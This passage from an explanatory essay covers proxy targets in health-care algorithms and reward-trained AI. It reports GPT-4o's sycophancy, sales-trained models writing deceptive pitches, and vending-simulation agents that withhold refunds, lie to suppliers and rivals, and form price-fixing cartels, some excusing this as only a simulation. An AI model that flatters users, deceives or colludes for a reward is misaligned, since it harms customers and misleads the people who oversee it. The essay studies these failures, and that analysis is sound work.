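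The number of chronic conditions is a closer measure of need than cost, but a condition is recorded only if someone diagnoses it. The hospital's Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than its White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker, so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them. The count may therefore understate how much sicker they were.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows that a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes underestimates the risk of the disease for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Frequent visits can instead make a model overestimate risk. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which sinusitis and colon cancer screening were significant predictors. Neither is related to strokes, but both are common in the records of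 people who see doctors often.

The differences in blood sugar and kidney function are some of the study's strongest evidence because laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, although a result exists only if someone orders the test.

Even with a perfect record of illness, the hospital would not know whom to enrol. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that better labels cannot completely solve the problem, because decisions often depend on what would happen under other circumstances. For instance, if a patient had a good year because a nurse phoned her every week, a model trained on how ill she was will classify her as not needing the nurse.

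The hospital wants to know the uplift, or how much the programme would improve each patient's health. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this and note that health systems assume the people with the greatest needs will benefit most. Phone companies made a similar assumption about the customers most likely to leave, and Ascarza's experiments showed that it was wrong. The assumption may be more reasonable for sick people, but comparing targets on past records cannot test it.

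### Practice and rules since 2019

Eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American. Researchers have since made checking the choice of target standard practice. The bias checklist, for example, includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

In 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in medical algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. The resulting review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, searched 11,500 citations and found 58 relevant studies. Most of these (41) dealt only with ways to reduce bias or disparities, while 14 dealt only with the effects of algorithms on disparities.

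In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule on discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. It includes a section on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the term covers anything that supports clinical decisions, from software to a paper flowchart. Hospitals and other organisations under the rule have to look for discrimination in the tools they use and reduce it. They had until May 2025 to comply, but by then changing priorities and a major reorganisation at HHS had made enforcement uncertain, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*.

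In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's gender identity provisions. The ruling did not strike down the section on decision tools, and HHS confirmed in a Federal Register notice (2026) that all the remaining provisions are still in force.

Meanwhile, the government has abandoned another way of challenging a biased algorithm. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. For decades, federal agencies also applied it to "disparate impact", where a neutral policy harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. A clear example is an algorithm that does not use race but requires Black patients to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. The National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026) explains that only the government has been able to enforce the disparate-impact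 rules since a Supreme Court decision in 2001.

The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025, and HHS (2026) announced the same change in July 2026. The HHS rule took effect immediately and without public consultation, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The 2024 rule still requires a hospital that uses a cost-based score to look for discrimination, but it is unclear whether HHS would act against unintended bias.

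## Approval and sales as training signals for language models

Nobody in the health-care study asked the patients whether their care had helped them. Asking people directly looks like the natural remedy for a distant proxy such as cost, and companies that run chat assistants do it routinely. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and the company can then use those ratings to train the language model, the program that writes the answers.

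The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a question, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The reward is the proxy and the training process is the optimiser.

### Thumbs-up as a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model exploits quirks in the people who judge its answers, so the answers look better without being better.

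According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which pushed the model towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its other account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail about the training.

OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for the model, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked good when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

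The company doesn't give the weights, but an invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a user asks whether his business plan is good. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings. A flattering answer scores 5 on the main signal and 9 on the ratings.

| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
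| 25% | 7.25 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

If two changes each shift 25 points of weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. Training then makes flattering answers more common.

The ratings had some value. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But researchers already knew that approval favours agreement. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), an economics paper, cites a 2024 study by Sharma and co-authors, which found that people favour answers that match their beliefs, and that training on those preferences can sometimes make a model more sycophantic and less truthful.

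### Why the tests looked good

Before a launch, OpenAI tested the model with questions about subjects such as maths and coding, and checked whether malicious users could get dangerous help from it. Expert testers also talked to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". A small share of users then got the new version in an A/B test, which compared the two versions on thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT.

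The model did well on the test questions, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. It also did well in the A/B test, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings to see whether the training had worked. The health-care developers had made a similar mistake when they tested a model of costs by how well it predicted costs.

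*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation for *The New York Times*, describes the decision based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the team that ran ChatGPT considered the share of people who returned each day or week an important measure.

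The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although some found the model's behaviour slightly off. But three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, the company launched HH because the user data looked good.

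The testers were comparing the answers with a written standard of behaviour, while users were only showing whether they liked them. When the two groups disagreed, the most likely explanation was that the user data left something out. Still, the decision to follow the user data was easy to defend at the time, because a company that lets a few colleagues' impressions overrule every experiment loses most of the benefit of experimenting.

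### What users saw

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". More dangerously, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI.

On Sunday night the company changed the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

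Users liked HH in the test but complained about it a few days later. One likely reason is that a thumbs-up rates a single answer, and praise that is pleasant once can be irritating or suspicious the twentieth time. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, so most people may still have liked the new version.

OpenAI went back to the previous version, from late March, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because an older one would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

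OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results are good. Such a test works like Spotify's guardrail metrics. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, and offer a choice of personalities. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and that a full solution would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so it was possible to measure the problem.

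### Do return visits correct for flattery?

Bing's engineers chose sessions per user as a metric because satisfied people come back. OpenAI's flattering version also did better on return visits, at least during the test. But while people mostly use a search engine to get something done and then leave, they may return to a chat assistant for company, whether or not its advice is any good.

Before the April update, OpenAI and researchers at MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may use it more. But a company that tries to increase use will still learn most from the people who are doing worst.

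*The New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases span months and several versions of ChatGPT, so the April update cannot explain them all. They come from reporting, not a controlled study, and some of these people might have had a crisis anyway.

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman said the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and, according to experts, was safer, but some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its strongest competition ever. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by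 the end of the year.

The HH update was a proxy failure, because it embarrassed OpenAI and the company withdrew it. Milder flattery that draws no ridicule could instead be a conflict of interest, if it keeps users coming back without benefiting them. The strength of that conflict depends partly on how the company earns money from the assistant. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so extra conversations only cost the company money unless they lead subscribers to stay. If the assistant carries advertisements, a longer conversation can bring in revenue by itself, as repeated searches did for Bing.

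### Training a model on sales

A purchase looks like a more serious judgement than a thumbs-up because the customer has to pay. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested purchases as a reward by training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon.

The model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products. Twenty simulated buyers read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played all the buyers as different characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

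El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the pitch that most buyers chose and the reasoning it had written before that pitch. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each buyer had thought of the two pitches, which could teach it which parts had appealed to people and which had put them off.

They then had the trained models write pitches for another 1,024 products. GPT-4o, a more capable model, checked each pitch against the product's description for unfair or deceptive sales practices of the kind that American consumer law forbids. In one example, the untrained model's pitch did not mention what a watch case was made of. The pitch written after rejection fine-tuning referred to the case's "high-quality materials", and the one written after text feedback described soft, flexible silicone, which the product description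 did not mention.

El and Zou ran similar experiments with campaign speeches based on politicians' biographies and social media posts based on news articles.

### What the headline figures measure

The paper's summary pairs each gain with a rise in bad behaviour, but some of the pairs come from different models or training methods.

| Headline figure | Model and method | What changed |
|---|---|---|
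| 6.3% more sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Chosen in 56.3% of contests with the untrained model |
| 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, text feedback | From 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches |
| 4.9% more votes | Llama, text feedback | Chosen in 54.9% of contests |
| 22.3% more election disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | From 5.70% to 6.97% of speeches |
| 12.5% more populist rhetoric | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | From 26.7% to 30.0% of speeches |
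| 7.5% more engagement | Qwen, text feedback | Chosen in 57.5% of contests |
| 188.6% more disinformation in posts | Qwen, text feedback | From 1.66% to 4.79% of posts |
| 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour | Qwen, text feedback | From 1.60% to 1.86% of posts |

The gains are percentage points above 50%, the score expected if the two models were equally good. The simulated shoppers had to buy one of the two products, so "6.3% more sales" means that the trained model won more contests while total purchases stayed the same. The figures for bad behaviour are relative increases, which look large when the starting rate is small. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024.

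That rise could easily be noise. El and Zou ran the automated judge three times on each set of pitches, and the whole difference comes from the first run. The judge flagged 18, 26 and 26 of Llama's pitches before training, and 28, 26 and 26 after text feedback. Qwen's rise in deceptive marketing was clearer, from about 9 flagged pitches to 15 after rejection fine-tuning, but its pitches sold no better than before. So with these buyers, neither model clearly became both more successful and more deceptive.

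Stronger evidence comes from an appendix, in which the simulated buyers were described only by age, sex, income, education and whether they lived in the city or the country. After training with text feedback, Llama won 57.1% of contests against its untrained version, and the average number of flagged pitches rose from 25 to 37. Every run after training had more flagged pitches than any run before it.

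Outside sales, the results also depended on the model and the audience. After training, Qwen's social media posts contained many more invented numbers, while Llama's contained fewer. With the second audience, election disinformation did not change on average and the promotion of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Populist language increased with both models and both audiences, though a candidate's supporters might not see that as a fault.

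### Would real buyers reward the same pitches?

El and Zou asked people to compare pitches for 49 products written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), nearly the same rate as simulated buyers. Only 38 people made these comparisons, so the agreement between people and simulated buyers is less certain than it looks.

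The test shows that the trained model's pitches appealed to people, but not that deception was the reason. At a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches would have been deceptive. The participants also spent no money. A real shopper can read reviews or return the product, and El and Zou acknowledge that real people might penalise false claims.

A model's score can also depend on which simulated customer is used. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites a sales test in which researchers scored the same models with two different simulated customers, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.24. A model that learns to please one simulated customer may therefore have learned that customer's quirks.

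The automated judge was fairly reliable in a small check, agreeing with a human verdict on 18 of 20 pitches. But its instructions were to assess whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, not whether the pitch itself made a claim that the description did not support. It could therefore have missed ordinary exaggeration.

The models misrepresented products despite an instruction to stay "true to the provided description". The reward depended only on which pitch the buyers chose, so a winning pitch counted as a success even if it broke the instruction. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election material but accepted the sales material.

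Instructions to be honest can fail even without training. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four larger models write product listings in a simulated marketplace. When the models were under pressure to beat their rivals, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, despite instructions to be honest. This measure is much stricter than El and Zou's, which counts whole pitches that might break the law. Rewording the instruction helped little. The most effective version included a warning that a seller that lied would lose its reputation, but it worked well on only two of the four models.

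### Training for profit in 2026

Another experiment supports the idea that training on commercial success makes a model less honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each seller had a minimum acceptable price and each buyer a maximum. Each side sent a message and a price every round until they reached a deal.

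The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a seller and rewarded it for capturing a larger share of the gap between those two limits. Training raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the method. With the second method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically paid more than the goods were worth to it. An automated judge rated the seller's honesty from 0 to 4, and the rating fell by up to 0.72 after training.

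However, the lies may not have produced the profit. Five untrained models, including some of the most capable available, also misled each other about their limits, but doing so did not get them better prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute more of the harm from training to aggressive offers than to the wording of the messages. They trained only one small model, with simulated customers and an automated judge, so their study has most of the same weaknesses as El and Zou's.

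The main contrary result comes from a trial with real shoppers. Tannenbaum trained a sales agent, Javo, on 4.6 million commercial conversations, with one stage rewarding replies that came before a booking or a sign that the customer wanted to buy. Between May and September 2026, 100 websites randomly divided 14.8 million visitors between Javo, an agent based on the general-purpose model GPT-5.2, and no agent. Some sites also included human staff.

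Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent. Customers returned 4.0% of orders, against 4.1% without an agent, and complaints did not rise. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's replies and 0.56% of the other agent's.

Unlike El and Zou's training, Javo's included 34,000 examples that taught the model not to offer unauthorised discounts or make claims that were missing from the shop's catalogue. A filter also checked prices, discounts and statements about shop policy before customers saw them. Tannenbaum tested what happened without the examples. The sales score with simulated customers hardly changed, at 7.13 out of 10 instead of 7.01. On a test of serving customers within a shop's rules, the model's success rate was 65% before any sales training, 58% after sales training without the examples, and 73% with them. Training on sales alone therefore made the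 model worse at following the rules, which fits El and Zou's concern. Adding the examples as a constraint more than reversed that decline and barely lowered the sales score.

Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and he reports no independent review or public registration of the study's plan. Many of the websites came from his own network of clients. The results also imply, surprisingly, that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less per visitor than no agent, since Javo earned 10% more than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent. Until someone outside the company repeats the experiment, it is better evidence that constraints can work than of the size of their effect.

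### A judgement made too early

A thumbs-up reflects how good an answer seems just after the user has read it, while a purchase reflects how good a product seems before the buyer has used it. Training can increase approval or sales by improving what the customer gets, or by improving only the impression it makes, as flattery and false claims do.

In El and Zou's experiment, both pitches described the same product, so buyers could not get a better product by choosing the winning pitch. A model that answers questions, however, can raise its ratings by giving better answers. Ratings should therefore be a good training signal when users can check an answer immediately, for instance by running code. They are a poor one for advice about a business plan, because the user may not find out for a year whether the advice was good.

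One response is to wait for a later signal, such as complaints. In the marketplace that Yang and colleagues simulated, the platform could not check whether a listing was true, but it saw how many customers complained. It lowered a seller's reputation by

penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ),

and by nothing if the complaint rate was below τ. The threshold τ, about 7.5%, forgives the complaints that even an honest seller gets by mistake. The constant c sets the overall severity. Reputation runs from 0 to 1 and λ is about 3.6, so each complaint above the threshold costs the most trusted seller 4.6 times as much as the least trusted one. This compensates for buyers who trust a seller and are therefore slower to notice a lie.

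Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a penalty that counted every complaint. Dishonest sellers lost customers, which protected buyers even while the lying continued. The penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when a fall in reputation also triggered a request to reconsider what might have caused it. The share of false features then fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model.

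The simulation assumes that buyers misled by a false claim will complain at a known rate, but many would never find out they were misled. Someone who buys a "clinically tested" cream usually cannot tell whether anyone tested it. The long-term satisfaction that OpenAI promised to measure can also miss harm, because a user who lost money on a bad business may still remember ChatGPT's encouragement fondly.

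## AI agents told to make money or to shop

El and Zou had to retrain a model to make it pursue sales. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own, can pursue a goal without retraining. Someone states the goal in one sentence of the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts, and the agent looks for ways to reach it.

A one-sentence instruction to an AI agent is much easier to change than a bank's bonus scheme, but it leaves out nearly everything a shop owner cares about. For the rest, the agent relies on behavior it learned in training, so two models given the same instruction can treat customers in opposite ways.

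### A year behind a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It searches for wholesalers, orders stock by email, moves it from a storeroom to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. The site costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes out of business.

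Some of the simulated suppliers quote absurd prices or change the offer after agreeing to it, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, good suppliers close down, and customers write in to demand refunds. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent gets tools for keeping notes and setting reminders.

Andon tells the agent to maximise profits and its bank balance, and says it will be "judged solely on" that balance at the end of the year. In at least some of the 2026 runs, Andon also told agents to do whatever it takes. A human manager whose boss asks for more profit will normally assume that the law still applies, but the word "solely" makes that assumption harder to keep.

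In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but Andon scores each one on its own balance. The simulated customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so price wars are common.

### What the final balance leaves out

The balance has the same weakness as yearly margin, because it leaves out anything that happens after the last day. Suppose a regular customer buys one drink a week, which earns the shop $1, and asks for a $2 refund on a faulty one. If refusing has a 10% chance of losing him, it costs the shop an expected 10 cents for every week left in the year. With 52 weeks left, that comes to $5.20, more than the refund, but with fewer than 20 weeks left it is less than the refund. A shop that expected to trade for many years would refund him in either case.

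The simulation may not give the agent even this weak reason to pay refunds. Andon mentions that price, weather, season and day of the week influence sales, but doesn't mention how the agent treated earlier customers. If that treatment has no effect on later sales, the agent can refuse a refund and keep the money without losing future business.

The balance also excludes the cost of running the agent. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year costs $810 in fees with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $104 with its GPT-6 Sol. Astra's average balance is $1,087 higher than Sol's before fees and $381 higher after them.

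### Refunds promised and not paid

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, avoided paying refunds as a way to make money when it ran a vending machine business. It ended the year with an average of $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. When a customer asked for a refund for an expired Snickers bar, the agent agreed but did not pay. Claude World quotes the agent's review of the year, which listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

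The agent also got a 40% price cut from a supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. But it had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited its three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the agent congratulated itself: "My pricing coordination worked!" Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied doing so some simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

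Refusing a refund hurts one customer, who has already paid for something faulty, while a cartel overcharges every customer slightly, and they have no way of knowing it.

### Does better behaviour cost money?

The next version, Opus 4.7, raised the average balance to $10,937. It received hundreds of refund requests and paid none of them. Opus 4.8 followed in May 2026, and it behaved much better and earned much less. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often, and that Andon found none of the deception or attempts to control rivals it had seen in earlier versions.

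Most of the losses Andon describes had causes other than honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on a "membership". It often left the machine mostly empty. In the Arena it priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and kept the price there after sales had stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

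Bargaining is the only item on the list where honesty may have affected the result. Opus 4.7 used invented quotes from competitors to talk suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of that difference could be due to Opus 4.8's honesty. But Opus 4.8 also did much better when Andon limited its reasoning, which suggests that it was partly confused by its own notes.

Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it and concluded that the rules did not forbid coordination. It then raised its main drinks prices by about 34%. Suppose a can costs $1 wholesale and sells for $1.50. A 34% increase brings the price to $2.01 and doubles the profit on each can, so total profit rises even if sales fall by nearly half.

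When Opus 4.8 did refuse to collude, it usually seemed to be avoiding punishment, whereas an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons for refusing. Both kinds of refusal protect customers equally well during the test. But in a shop where nobody checks, an agent that refuses only to avoid being caught would have no reason to refuse.

### Fable 5 and the plausible excuse

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, tested in June, went back to some of the old tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also falsely told a supplier that it had a cheaper competing quote.

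In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations that Andon runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because if the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high.

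Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". The agent had already recognized that price-fixing was illegal, so explaining competition law to it would probably have changed little.

The collusion did not win it the games. It finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

### Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3

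In July, Andon tested Claude Opus 5 in the Arena against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Press accounts disagree about who won. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, summarises an article whose headline said that Opus 5 colluded with its rivals "to win", but in the balances it gives, Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that Opus 5 earned a record $11,182 in competition, but Andon Labs' own leaderboard lists that figure as Opus 5's average when running a machine alone.

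Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. According to TechRepublic, it also broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Breaking a truce would have helped customers where the agents had agreed to stop undercutting each other, at least until they agreed to another truce.

The agents could report each other to management. Every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing happened afterwards. An agent that tested reporting once would have learned that it could ignore the channel.

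Across those six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save both money and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and that there was no clear penalty. Once an agent has decided not to pay, reading complaints only adds expense, so customers with valid claims do no better than those with invalid ones.

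Sol paid about $109 in refunds per game, or 1.5% of its final balance. If Opus 5 had paid as much, it would have finished about $108 lower and still been second. The two agents may not have received the same number of complaints, so this is only a rough estimate of how much Opus 5 gained by refusing refunds. Opus 4.6's own estimate of "hundreds of dollars" also suggests a small sum, since even $500 would have been about 6% of its balance.

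### What later models did

In September, Andon tested three more models. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. Models often misremember prices, and this rule helps avoid counting those errors as lies.

Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and had failed to get the price down to $1.00. It told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

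The table shows average balances for agents running a machine alone.

| Model | Balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Paid no refunds, invented quotes, formed cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Paid all refunds, quoted real prices |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Paid almost no refunds, invented quotes, joined cartels |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, did not collude |
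| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused refunds, lied to suppliers, did not collude |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Refused most refunds, lied to suppliers and rivals, did not collude |

GPT-6 Sol is the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers, and it also sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 received some shipments twice and recorded in its notes a standing policy of hiding this from the supplier. As models improve, some kinds of misconduct disappear from a company's next model, but others persist or appear somewhere new.

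### Did the goal require the misconduct?

An agent can evidently do well at this game without cheating its customers. The model with the highest balance in the table never lied. GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena while paying every refund, though it joined some price cartels. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5.

The models also differ in skill, so these comparisons do not show that cheating is unprofitable. When each model ran a machine alone, Opus 4.7 earned far more than GPT-5.5 while paying no refunds. A fair test would run the same model many times, with and without a rule against each practice, and compare the balances.

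Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, reports Andon's estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Even GPT-6 Astra earns only a quarter of that. An agent could therefore have increased its earnings far more by finding better suppliers and keeping the machine full than by withholding a few hundred dollars in refunds.

Lies to suppliers may be worth more. The invented soda quote cut the agent's cost by 35 cents a can, which would save $700 on 2,000 cans. By contrast, misleading the other side did not bring better prices in the bargaining experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues. At least some of the simulated suppliers in Vending-Bench apparently accept buyers' claims about competing quotes, whereas a real wholesaler might ask for an invoice.

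But an agent that maximises only the balance has a reason to refuse a refund even if refusing saves just $2, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem would predict. The small size of the gain matters to the owner, because ordering the agent to pay valid refunds would cost about 1% or 2% of the balance, on the Arena figures, and most owners would readily accept that if they knew they had a choice.

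For a real owner, much of this conduct would be a proxy failure, because the balance at the end of December does not include the cost of a price-fixing investigation that begins in March or the future sales lost when customers stop using the machine. But if refusing refunds never led to lost trade or a penalty, it would be a conflict of interest between the owner and the customers.

### A prompt that neither asked for misconduct nor forbade it

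Andon's forceful wording could partly explain its results. Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, and Harper Jung, a doctoral student there, tested agents that were told neither to cut legal and ethical corners nor to avoid doing so. The agents managed a simulated vending machine business for a year and had to maximise profits. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that Soltes and Jung found a "broad pattern" of misconduct, including unpaid refunds and price-fixing.

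Soltes says that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it to make more money. That fits the reasoning in Andon's logs, where agents often name the rule before they break it, which makes confusion an unlikely explanation. An owner who reads the logs therefore has a good chance of spotting the plan, as long as agents keep writing down their reasons.

The finding gives reason to doubt that a neutral prompt is safe. Employers rarely tell a new shop assistant not to collude with competitors, because they can rely on the person's upbringing, conscience and fear of prison. With an AI agent, they rely on whatever its developer trained into it, which the table suggests can change from one version to the next.

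### "Customers are part of the simulation anyway"

Perhaps the agents knew that nobody was getting hurt. Bluffing at poker or bankrupting a friend at Monopoly does not show how a person would treat a customer, and an agent that recognizes that it is in a simulation may likewise be playing a game.

Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Andon Labs thinks this awareness often helped Fable 5 excuse what it did. The rate of misconduct in these tests is therefore a poor forecast of the rate in a real shop.

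The objection does not explain why Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to get it to. If nothing in the simulation mattered, it could have committed fraud too. Andon speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what does serious harm. Or its training may have covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing.

Awareness of being in a simulation can also make an agent behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what punishments the designers might have programmed into the simulation, and turned down collusion for that reason. It might have accepted in a real shop with no such punishments.

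A real shop would look much the same to the agent as the test does, with the same kind of emails from strangers about stale chocolate. An owner who relies on the agent to treat real people well therefore also relies on it never to mistake them for simulated ones.

Real businesses should show whether agents cheat customers, but so far they have provided little evidence. By August 2025, agents were running seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, choosing the stock, prices and suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent their own businesses and try to make a profit from the public. All fifteen businesses it lists have lost money, from $18 to $503, and they have made only twelve sales between them, so the agents have had little chance to cheat customers.

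### The shopkeeper that could not say no

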